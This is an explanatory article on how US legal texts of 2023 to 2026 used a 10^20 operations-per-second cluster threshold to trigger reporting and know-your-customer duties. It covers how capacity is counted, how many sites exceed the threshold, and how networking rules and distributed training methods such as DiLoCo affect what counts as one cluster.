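# Computing-cluster capacity thresholds as triggers for reporting and know-your-customer duties

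## Computing clusters, training compute and the laws at issue

A computing-cluster capacity threshold is a legal test based on the size of a computer installation. If the machines in the installation could together perform more than a stated number of arithmetic operations per second, its owner or operator has certain duties, regardless of what software it runs. Governments have taken an interest in such tests because training the most capable AI models requires enormous amounts of computation, which comes from large, expensive installations that few firms can afford. The more common legal test instead measures the computation a developer used to train a particular model.

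In October 2023, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the best-known capacity threshold, 10^20 operations per second for machines joined by a fast network in a single data centre. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill on the safety of large AI models, used the same figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order four months later. In November 2026, however, a capacity threshold of a different design took effect in US export controls.

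### What a training cluster is

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, often many billions of them, to improve its outputs. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done in parallel. Developers therefore use specialised chips, called AI accelerators, that perform many simple operations at once. Each server holds a few of these chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections, and data centres house the servers in racks.

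A computing cluster is many machines joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one task. When thousands of chips train one model, each chip holds part of the model or processes part of the data, and the chips must keep exchanging results before they can go on. Over slow links, they would spend most of their time waiting. The same number of chips spread over a thousand unconnected offices would have the same theoretical computing capacity but would be nearly useless for training a large model. This is presumably why the legal definitions include a minimum network speed as well as a minimum capacity.

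*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes advanced models as trained in data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators. Developers also use these data centres to run finished models for the public (inference). The hardware can often switch between training and inference, and its capacity is the same for both.

### Who owns, operates and rents one

A cluster's owner, its operator and the developer training a model on it may be one company or several. In early 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, Meta kept its computing power mainly for its own use, while OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google. The operators of the largest networks of data centres are called hyperscalers. Most developers rent computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme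 for Compute Providers*, judged that AI needs too much of it for most developers to build and maintain their own data centres.

The usual form of rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider supplies processing, storage or networking and the customer runs its own software on it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency behind the federal rules discussed here, says in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that IaaS attracts customers because they avoid the direct cost of maintaining and operating the servers. Someone who types a question into a chatbot also uses a distant cluster, but does not rent it in this sense, because the company behind the chatbot decides which model runs there. Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that make computing power available for AI work, and they exclude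 such ready-made services from the definition.

Customers may buy computing through a reseller, a firm that opens an account with a large provider and sells access to others. BIS considered foreign resellers a particular difficulty because they might not keep records of who their customers were. The provider could then know exactly how heavily its machines were being used without knowing who was using them.

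Private companies now own most of the large installations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the total performance in its dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true shift may be larger, because companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of what they own. That gap in the public record is one reason a government might want a duty to report. Ownership is also a poor guide to who does the computing, since public bodies can rent from private owners through the cloud.

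Drafters have to decide which of these parties a rule should bind. The Biden administration's order applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, while California's bill applied to a person who operated one. The choice of verb makes no difference for a company that builds a data centre, fills it with its own chips and runs it, but it could matter a good deal where one company finances the chips and another runs them. Drafters also have to decide how to treat a company that rents to nobody. Egan and Heim thought it might be desirable for large technology firms to monitor and record their own internal use, and Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not escape the duties of a customer by classing its work as internal.

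### Capacity and training compute

Capacity and training compute are easy to confuse, partly because people call both of them "compute" and both are very large powers of ten. Capacity is a rate, the number of operations a cluster could perform each second. Training compute is a total, the number of operations used to train a model over weeks or months. The difference is like that between a power station's rating in megawatts, which is fixed when it is built, and the energy it has delivered, which depends on how long and how hard it has run.

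One formula connects them:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A cluster's capacity is its theoretical maximum speed, the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each. The manufacturer specifies the peak speed, which depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number. The same chip performs more operations per second at lower precision. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that a real workload achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because some part of a large installation is usually broken. The last term is the length of the run.

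Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that training runs at 40% utilisation. A cluster of 1,000 chips then has a capacity of 1,000 × 10^15 = 10^18 operations per second, of which training uses 4 × 10^17. After a million seconds, or about twelve days, the training compute is 4 × 10^23 operations. The table varies the number of chips and the running time and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

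| Chips | Capacity (operations per second) | Running time | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 1 million seconds (about 12 days) | 4 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 10 million seconds (about 116 days) | 4 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 1 million seconds (about 12 days) | 4 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | none; the cluster stands idle | 0 |

A developer with 1,000 chips can reach the same training compute as one with 10,000 by training for about ten times as long, even though the larger cluster has ten times the capacity. A cluster also keeps its full capacity when idle, so a law based on capacity would treat an idle cluster the same as a busy one.

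The Biden administration's order set its two main thresholds at 10^26 total operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. A cluster exactly at the capacity threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds to train a model at the model threshold. At 40% utilisation, it would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, if it did little else.

The quantities also become known at different times. An owner can calculate capacity from a chip order and a specification sheet before switching on any machines. Training compute is only a planned figure until the run ends. A cloud provider is then fairly well placed to estimate it because, as Egan and Heim point out, providers already bill by the chip-hour (one chip in use for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into operations. For the run in the first row of the table, the bill would show about 278,000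 chip-hours. The provider knows the peak speed of its chips, so it can calculate that the run used at most 10^24 operations. To find the actual figure of 4 × 10^23, it also needs the utilisation rate, which the bill does not contain.

### Two triggers and two duties

A cluster trigger imposes legal duties when a computing installation reaches a set capacity, regardless of what runs on it. These duties fall on whoever owns or operates the hardware, which may be a company that has never trained a model. A model trigger depends instead on a property of a model, usually its training compute, and the duties generally fall on the developer.

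A BIS proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a US company to notify the agency if it planned, within six months, either to carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or to acquire or develop a cluster above the capacity threshold. BIS explained that the government needed to know how many US companies were developing powerful general-purpose models, how many planned to, and how many had the necessary hardware. A trigger based only on training runs would miss some companies with the hardware, because a company with a large cluster and no declared training plans would have nothing to report.

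A cluster threshold can trigger a duty to report the cluster to the government. The 2023 order required reports of a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A threshold can also trigger a duty to screen the customers who rent the cluster, which means establishing who they are and, in some versions, what they intend to do. A government could use a register of clusters to see where large-scale training could happen, but not to identify the customers. Screening creates records of who they are, which may stay with the provider until an official asks for them.

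Lawyers call a duty to screen customers a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, a term from banking. Egan and Heim describe KYC as a standard that banks developed to identify their clients and verify their identities. International rules against money laundering now require financial institutions to make these checks, keep records and act against illicit money flows. By 2023 Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, had proposed a similar scheme for AI computing.

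The legal texts do not always keep the triggers apart. California's bill combined a cluster trigger with a model trigger, requiring the operator of a large cluster to screen a customer only when the customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", meaning one above certain thresholds of training compute and cost. The federal cloud proposal of January 2024 relied even less on cluster capacity. Its identity checks on foreign customers would have applied to US IaaS providers in general, with no minimum capacity, while its separate duty to report foreign customers concerned the training of large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The proposal belongs in this history because it would have required firms that rent out clusters to screen their customers, and because the order behind it used the capacity figure in its provisional definition of such models.

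### The laws and proposals by date

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a model trigger and a cluster trigger.
- 29 January 2024: BIS publishes its proposal for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report certain training runs.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes its proposal for quarterly reports on large training runs and large clusters.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, including its screening duties for cluster operators.
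- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Newsom signs SB 53, a California AI safety law with a model trigger and no duties for cluster operators.
- 19 November 2026: The export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, with a capacity threshold for data centres that serve companies based in China and certain other countries.

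## How 10^20 operations per second is counted

Whether a cluster exceeds the threshold depends on the peak speed of its chips. Manufacturers publish different peak speeds for different kinds of arithmetic, and a chip's highest can easily be four times its lowest. The number of chips that triggers a legal duty therefore depends on which speed the drafters meant. Three American texts used the 10^20 figure, and the drafters of all three left the choice of speed partly unspecified.

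### The wording of the three texts

The Biden administration's order applied to a cluster with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity of" 10^20 operations per second, counted in either integer or floating-point arithmetic, and specified that this capacity was for AI training. Integer operations work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations work on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Taken literally, "of" would cover only a cluster at exactly 10^20, which nobody can have intended. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) uses "at least" instead, and BIS used "greater than" in its September 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024). Those two phrases differ only for a cluster at exactly 10^20.

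The references to training might matter more. In the order and the BIS proposal, the capacity must be for training AI, so an owner could argue that a speed no one can use in training does not count. The California bill applies the training condition to the machines instead. If they can train AI, their full theoretical maximum seems to count, at whatever kind of arithmetic they do fastest.

All three texts use a cluster's theoretical maximum speed rather than the speed it achieves. This avoids disputes about utilisation, which only the operator can measure. The drawback is that the test treats chips with equal ratings as equally useful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful for large-scale training than Nvidia's H100, despite the MI300X's higher theoretical speed, because its software was less mature.

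Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a cluster can run trained models. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's peak speed, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes its inference performance as comparable on some workloads because of its fast memory. A cluster would need roughly 700,000 H20s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, but a much smaller one could serve a very large number of users.

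BIS added two counting rules that the other texts lack. One concerns the calculation that makes up most of AI training, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chips do this in a single step, so an engineer could reasonably count it as one operation or two. BIS specified two, which it described as the industry's convention. Counting it as one would have halved every chip's calculated speed, and a cluster would have needed twice as many chips to reach the threshold.

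The other rule was that owners should calculate capacity "without sparsity". Some chips can skip part of the work when enough of a model's numbers are zeros arranged in a regular pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed that results. Most training cannot use this feature. But neither the order nor the California bill clearly rules out counting the doubled speed, so an official could have argued that it was the true theoretical maximum.

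### Precision and the number of chips

None of the three texts specifies the numerical precision. A number stored in 8 bits is less exact than one stored in 16, but it takes up less memory and is quicker to multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that developers trained mainly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have more recently been moving to 8 bits. Developers usually do not disclose which precision they use, so the latest change is hard to date.

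For the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the numerical precision used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, puts the chip's speed at 1,979 trillion (about 1.98 × 10^15) operations per second at 8 bits, after halving Nvidia's published figure to exclude the gain from sparsity. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Dividing 10^20 by each speed gives the number of chips needed.

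| How the speed is counted | H100 chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|
| 16 bits, multiply-and-add as one operation | 202,000 |
| 16 bits, multiply-and-add as two operations | 101,000 |
| 8 bits, multiply-and-add as two operations | 50,500 |
| 8 bits, multiply-and-add as two operations, with sparsity | 25,300 |

The BIS rules leave only the two middle rows, which still differ by a factor of two. A company with 75,000 H100s would be well over the threshold at 8 bits and well under it at 16 bits.

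A cluster built from newer chips needs fewer of them to reach 10^20 operations per second. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s, or an average of 2.5 H100s per chip. If that comparison is at 8 bits, which is how Epoch AI measures data centres, about 20,200 of these chips would reach the threshold. At 16 bits, where they run at half the speed, it would take about 40,400.

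Some recent chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. If a chip of the same average speed ran twice as fast again at 4 bits, about 10,100 of them would reach the threshold. Under the order and the BIS proposal, whether 4-bit speed counts would presumably depend on whether developers can train with it, and that could change from one year to the next even if the law did not. US export controls largely avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length, so an H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16.

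"Theoretical maximum" is probably most naturally read as the fastest speed at a precision that developers use for training, which by 2024 arguably meant 8 bits. But an owner who preferred not to report could have defended the 16-bit figure, since most published comparisons of large clusters used it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used 16-bit speeds to calculate growth rates and the highest speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits to decide which systems to include.

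### How many sites pass the line

Probably no known cluster reached 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits when President Biden signed the order in October 2023. This is inferred from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which has data on about 500 systems from company announcements, existing lists and automated web searches. It includes a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. That minimum stayed below the equivalent of 1,000 H100s until August 2024, so the leading system must have been below the equivalent of 100,000. For chips that, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, that is just under 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits.

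The paper's growth trend also suggests that one or two clusters may already have exceeded 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits in October 2023. The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. Working backwards at 2.5 times per year gives about 5.5 × 10^19 for October 2023, or 1.1 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Google is the most likely owner of any cluster above the threshold that the compilers missed, because they captured less than 4% of its TPUs. They estimated that they had captured 10–20% of existing capacity across all owners.

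In September 2024, even after a mandatory survey of model developers, BIS could only put the number of companies over its model and cluster thresholds at "between zero and 15", according to the Federal Register.

Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the continuation of the 2025 dataset, now directs readers to a newer database of AI data centres. Epoch AI's researchers compile this database from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. They usually estimate a site's power capacity first, often from its cooling equipment, and then estimate how much computing the chips it probably uses could do with that power. The table shows the number of sites above the threshold in the data Epoch AI published in June 2026, excluding planned capacity.

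| Date | Sites over 10^20 at 8 bits | Sites over 10^20 at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| End of June 2025 | 12 | 5 |
| 11 June 2026 | 34 | 25 |

The 16-bit count for September 2024 was zero, but Colossus, which had just opened with about 100,000 H100s, was only about 1% below the threshold. Under Epoch AI's June 2026 timetable, the 8-bit count would reach 43 by the end of 2026, though construction projects often run late.

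These counts could be too high or too low. For most sites, Epoch AI expects its capacity estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time. Four of the 34 sites are above the threshold but within that margin of it, and four other tracked sites are below the threshold but within the same margin. A site may also contain more than one cluster, since its buildings may not share a fast network.

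On the other hand, the true number of sites is likely to be well above 34, because the data covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The researchers looked for the largest sites first, so they probably missed few of those, but a site just over 10^20 is no longer among the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an entry threshold of roughly 100 megawatts at full size, with a lower one outside the United States. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips. At that rate, a site with 50,500 H100s would need about 76 megawatts, so the researchers could have left it out of the database even though it was over the legal threshold at 8 bits. By September 2026 the database had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though some of those sites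 are still under construction.

The 34 sites are divided among 11 companies. Google has 12, Microsoft five, Meta four and Amazon three, and seven other companies have the remaining ten. One of those seven is Alibaba, whose site in China the American rules would not have covered. If a duty falls on companies, as most reporting duties do, the number subject to it in 2026 might still have been within the range BIS gave in 2024.

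### Why a fixed line catches more sites each year

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's top ten when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, so total computing speed per system grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

Faster chips alone would bring more owners over a fixed threshold. With performance per chip growing 1.6 times per year, the number of chips needed for 10^20 operations per second falls by more than a third annually, from 101,000 to about 25,000 after three years. Colossus had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion for twice the threshold capacity, which suggests $3.5 billion for a cluster at the threshold in early 2025. Over the period of the study, the cost of leading systems grew 1.9 times per year while their performance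 grew 2.5 times, so each unit of capacity became about 24% cheaper annually. If that continued, a cluster at the threshold would cost a little over $2 billion at the end of 2026.

The largest sites have recently grown faster than the older trend. Epoch AI found that the record for capacity at a single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The fit used only ten record-holders, and when the researchers varied the data within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added worldwide each quarter had been growing by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023.

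At any of these rates, the largest AI sites soon exceed the threshold. In September 2024, the largest in the world had a capacity of about 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. By June 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus, had the capacity of about 760,000 H100s, or seven and a half times the threshold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that a leading system in 2030 would perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second, 200 times the threshold.

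### Updating the line

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for models and clusters, in consultation with other departments, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The figure of 10^20 was to apply only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. The Secretary could have raised or lowered it, or specified a numerical precision for the operations. BIS expected the number of companies covered to rise as AI spread, but wrote in the Federal Register that updates to the thresholds might limit the increase. It asked for comments on the thresholds and meanwhile kept 10^20.

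Under the California bill, only another act of the legislature could have changed the 10^20 figure for clusters. The bill required a state agency to revise the training-compute thresholds for covered models by January 2027 and every year after that, but gave it no such task for clusters. With that figure fixed, more and more operators would have had to write screening policies, but the agency could have limited the number of customers they had to screen by raising the covered-model thresholds.

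The main reason to raise a cluster threshold is to keep it selective. If officials want to watch the few places where the most advanced training can happen, dozens of reports about ordinary commercial data centres will mostly take up their time. If left unchanged, the threshold would also reach smaller companies over the years, although a company that can spend $2 billion on hardware is not a small business.

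A threshold of 10^20 in September 2024, growing 3.3 times per year, would have reached about 8 × 10^20 by June 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, that higher threshold would have covered five sites instead of 34 at 8 bits, and none instead of 25 at 16 bits. The five belong to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI, the current owner of Colossus. A register of major AI computing would not be much use without Google, which would have dropped out altogether because it spreads its capacity over many sites and the largest has only about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

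A cluster also may not have to be near the frontier to matter. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest industry systems between 2019 and 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. If that ratio still held in June 2026, a record training run would have needed the equivalent of about 76,000 H100s, which exceeds the threshold at 8-bit precision but not at 16-bit. On this evidence, 10^20 was still a sensible reporting threshold in 2026, and perhaps a better one than in 2023, when hardly any cluster could have met it. The argument is weaker for duties heavier than a short report of a cluster's location and size, because they would cost more for each additional site.

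Specifying the numerical precision at which operations are counted seems more urgent than changing the threshold. Counting at 8 bits rather than 16 doubles a cluster's measured capacity, which is equivalent to seven to nine months of growth at recent rates, and counting at 4 bits could double it again. A regulator could also define the threshold as a share of the largest known cluster's capacity, similar to the 1% rule used for the 2025 dataset. The threshold would then rise as the largest cluster grew, without new legislation, but owners could no longer tell whether they exceeded it from a chip order and a specification sheet. They would need an official figure for the largest cluster, and the regulator would need reports from the owners of the largest clusters to calculate it.

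## How networking and location define one cluster

A capacity threshold needs a rule for which machines to add together. Suppose a company has 30,000 H100s in Ohio and another 30,000 in Texas. At 8-bit precision the two sites together exceed 10^20 operations per second but neither does alone, so the company's duties depend on whether the law treats them as one cluster. All three American texts set a minimum network speed for machines to count as one cluster, and one also required the machines to be in the same place.

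### What "transitively connected" means

The Biden administration's order added together machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". One Gbit/s is a billion bits per second. The order does not define "transitively connected", but the term has a standard meaning in mathematics. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. On that reading, two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable runs directly from one to the other. Take four machines in a row:

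A —(400 Gbit/s)— B —(200 Gbit/s)— C —(10 Gbit/s)— D

Under the order, A, B and C form one cluster, although A and C share no cable. D is outside it because its only link is too slow. If the minimum were 300 Gbit/s, the cluster would shrink to A and B.

Without the transitive rule, hardly any large installation would count as a cluster, because the machines are not all cabled directly to one another. Each server connects to a switch, which passes data on to other servers and switches.

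Training needs fast links because the chips exchange a lot of data. In data parallelism, a standard way of dividing the work, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. In each round, every group calculates a gradient (a list of suggested adjustments, one per parameter), and the groups must combine their gradients before they continue. OpenMLSys' *Architecture of Machine Learning Clusters*, a chapter of an open textbook, calculates that each copy of a model with 175 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, produces 700 gigabytes of gradients per round.

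Sending 700 gigabytes over a single 100 Gbit/s link would take 56 seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed, at which the same transfer would take about 26 hours. It also estimates that DeepSeek's V3 model needed about 235,000 rounds. Operators of large clusters therefore use many fast links in parallel.

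Fast links are easiest to build over short distances. SemiAnalysis, writing about the race to build 100,000-chip clusters, observed that the chips "generally need to be co-located" for high-speed networking. If chips always had to be co-located, the order's location condition would do no harm, because machines at distant sites could not train a large model together.

### How the later texts changed the test

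The California Legislature kept the 100 Gbit/s minimum in SB 1047 but dropped the requirement of a single data centre. BIS also dropped that requirement and raised the minimum to more than 300 Gbit/s. Without the single-data-centre requirement, a cluster can span several buildings or even cities if the links between them are fast enough. The higher minimum excludes older or cheaper installations whose machines communicate at between 100 and 300 Gbit/s.

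BIS gave no reason for either change in the Federal Register, though it invited comments on the new figures. The proposal raised the network speed threshold but dropped the order's location condition, so it could have covered some owners whom the order did not. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), described the proposal as adopting a "higher threshold" than the order, which is right about the network speed but doesn't account for the missing location condition.

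The location condition may not have disappeared entirely. Both SB 1047 and the proposed federal regulation still refer to "data center networking", and an owner could argue that a fibre line between two cities does not count. BIS was inconsistent, because its request for comments, in the same document as the proposed regulation, refers only to "networking", which would fairly clearly cover the line.

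The order's provisional definition of models that foreign customers might use for cyberattacks also included the location condition. A foreign customer could have stayed outside that definition by dividing a training run between two smaller sites, however large the model.

### Port, link or path

None of the three texts specifies where to measure network speed. It could be measured at a machine's port, on a link between two pieces of equipment, or along the whole path between two machines when the network is busy. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes Nvidia server racks with 18 trays of chips, each tray with four 400 Gbit/s ports. Each of these ports exceeds both the 100 and 300 Gbit/s thresholds. A server with four 200 Gbit/s ports would exceed the 300 Gbit/s threshold in the BIS test only if the owner had to add the port speeds together.

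Bandwidth measured over the whole path under load is much lower. According to OpenMLSys, actual bandwidth in real machine-learning clusters is generally between a quarter and a sixteenth of peak. A machine with a 400 Gbit/s port might therefore get only 25 to 100 Gbit/s, which would not meet even the order's requirement of more than 100 Gbit/s. A regulator would probably have rejected a reading that excluded so many of the clusters the drafters had in mind.

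Measuring each link separately can make two weakly connected halls count as one cluster. If a single 400 Gbit/s fibre joins two halls of 30,000 chips each, the halls are legally one cluster. But if every chip in a hall uses the fibre at once, each gets about 13 Mbit/s, less than a home connection. A fixed bandwidth threshold doesn't account for how many machines share the link. A minimum bandwidth per chip would, but an official would need a plan of the owner's network to check it.

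### Four difficult cases

The table applies the three definitions to some hypothetical installations, measuring speed at the link.

| Installation | 2023 order | SB 1047 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus, 6 × 10^19 each, linked at 400 Gbit/s | Over the threshold if the campus is "a single datacenter" | Over | Over |
| Two sites 1,000 km apart, 6 × 10^19 each, linked at 400 Gbit/s | Under | Over if the fibre is "data center networking" | Over if the fibre is "data center networking" |
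| One hall with three blocks of 4 × 10^19, linked at 200 Gbit/s | Over | Over | Under |
| One building, two owners with 6 × 10^19 each, separate networks | Under | Under | Under |

The campus case is the most ordinary of these, and the order leaves it unresolved because it does not define "data centre". Large developers treat neighbouring buildings as one machine. For example, Epoch AI reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. An owner who wanted to avoid reporting could still have called each building a separate data centre.

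An owner could use network design to stay below the BIS threshold, as in the divided hall, but the slower links between blocks would make ordinary training across the whole hall less efficient. The exemption would also be easy to lose, since one link of more than 300 Gbit/s between each pair of neighbouring blocks would merge all three into one cluster. Installing faster switches later would arguably count as "developing" a cluster, which the BIS proposal required owners to report.

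The shared building is harder to classify if the owners connect their networks. The machines then form one cluster, but each owner could say that it possesses only half. This is less of a problem under SB 1047 where one firm runs the whole building, because the bill's duties fell on whoever operated the cluster. The bill's definition of a person also includes a group "acting in concert", and the BIS definition of a company includes "any other organized group of persons". Two strangers who only rent neighbouring halls would probably fit neither definition.

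### Large companies already train across sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their machines without a central coordinator. It reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has disclosed the distances between them. Developers split training across sites mainly because it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts of electricity in each of several places than several thousand in one.

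According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. AIgazine, a secondary source, reports that the distance caused no meaningful loss of performance.

Epoch AI also modelled a much larger training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800 km fibre network. The sites would use 10 gigawatts in total to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each round of computing would take about five seconds, and the sites would then have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5%. Light takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so the main constraint is bandwidth. Neighbouring sites would need connections of 6 million Gbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less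 than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

This design uses ordinary data parallelism, so it should produce the same model as training on one campus. The order's location condition would have done little to keep it from being reported, because even the smallest of the 23 sites, at 300 megawatts, would have a capacity of about 6 × 10^20 operations per second. The government would have received reports of 23 clusters but might not have learned that they worked as one.

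Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power for one. More sites mean more permits, more complicated software and more links that can fail, and a future training method might need faster communication than long-distance fibre allows. But Microsoft is already planning a network of large AI data centres to train models across regions.

### Training over slow links

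A different line of research reduces the amount of data that sites have to exchange. Its best-known method is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many rounds without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved:

average change = (1/M) × sum over the M sites of (parameters before − parameters after)

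DiLoCo treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, carrying over part of the previous update as momentum. This works much better than simply averaging the copies. Epoch AI reports that sites could train for up to 500 rounds between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data they send by a factor of 500.

The original method still required a burst of communication at each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduced these bursts by exchanging only part of the model at a time, continuing training during the exchange, and compressing each number sent to four bits. It reports similar quality to ordinary training with 400 times less bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates the reduction at about 100 times. Either reduction would be enough to change which sites can train a model together.

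In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) had a central program collect updates from whichever sites were ready, so that sites no longer had to stay synchronised and a slow or broken one did not delay the rest. They also simulated the bandwidth that two data centres would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second rounds if the chips spent 90% of their time computing rather than waiting. The right-hand column of the table scales their results up to a trillion parameters, assuming that the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to model size.

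| Method | 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 104 Gbit/s | 20,800 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit updates | 1.7 Gbit/s | 340 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit updates | 0.43 Gbit/s | 86 Gbit/s |

On this rough calculation, two sites could train a trillion-parameter model together over a link below the 100 Gbit/s minimum. Longer rounds would reduce the required bandwidth further. In simulation, five-second rounds cut it from 0.43 to 0.08 Gbit/s for the smaller model with 4-bit updates.

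Douillard and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre. Ordinary training across the same regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower, but they call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

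Companies may use such methods to improve reliability as well as to avoid regulation. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, eight loosely connected groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for one tightly connected system. A company might therefore divide a hall into blocks for reliability alone, and would then lose little by using slow links between them. The method also let otherwise idle groups of chips join a run temporarily. A legal definition based on fixed links between machines does not fit such temporary groupings well.

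Start-ups have used similar techniques over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on different continents. According to Epoch AI, the machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for seven, so communication took up roughly 16% of the run. For INTELLECT-2, the company used more than 800 machines to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to have performed worse than the model it started from, though it is unclear whether decentralised training was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. In late 2025, another project was training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

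### How much quality and scale these methods give up

The evidence on quality is encouraging but comes from small models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo could beat ordinary training on the same amount of data, while communicating over 100 times less. But quality falls as the number of sites grows. Using the same research, Epoch AI calculated that a developer training at eight sites instead of one would need about 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six, although nobody has tested that.

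Most early studies measured only how well a model predicted text. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) described performance on practical tasks after fine-tuning as "underexplored". Douillard and colleagues have since compared models on standard benchmarks. At 9 billion parameters, the model trained with their method averaged 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on tasks involving images, while the one trained the ordinary way averaged 67.8 and 56.2. Their comparison that used the most computation trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (word fragments). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the order's model threshold.

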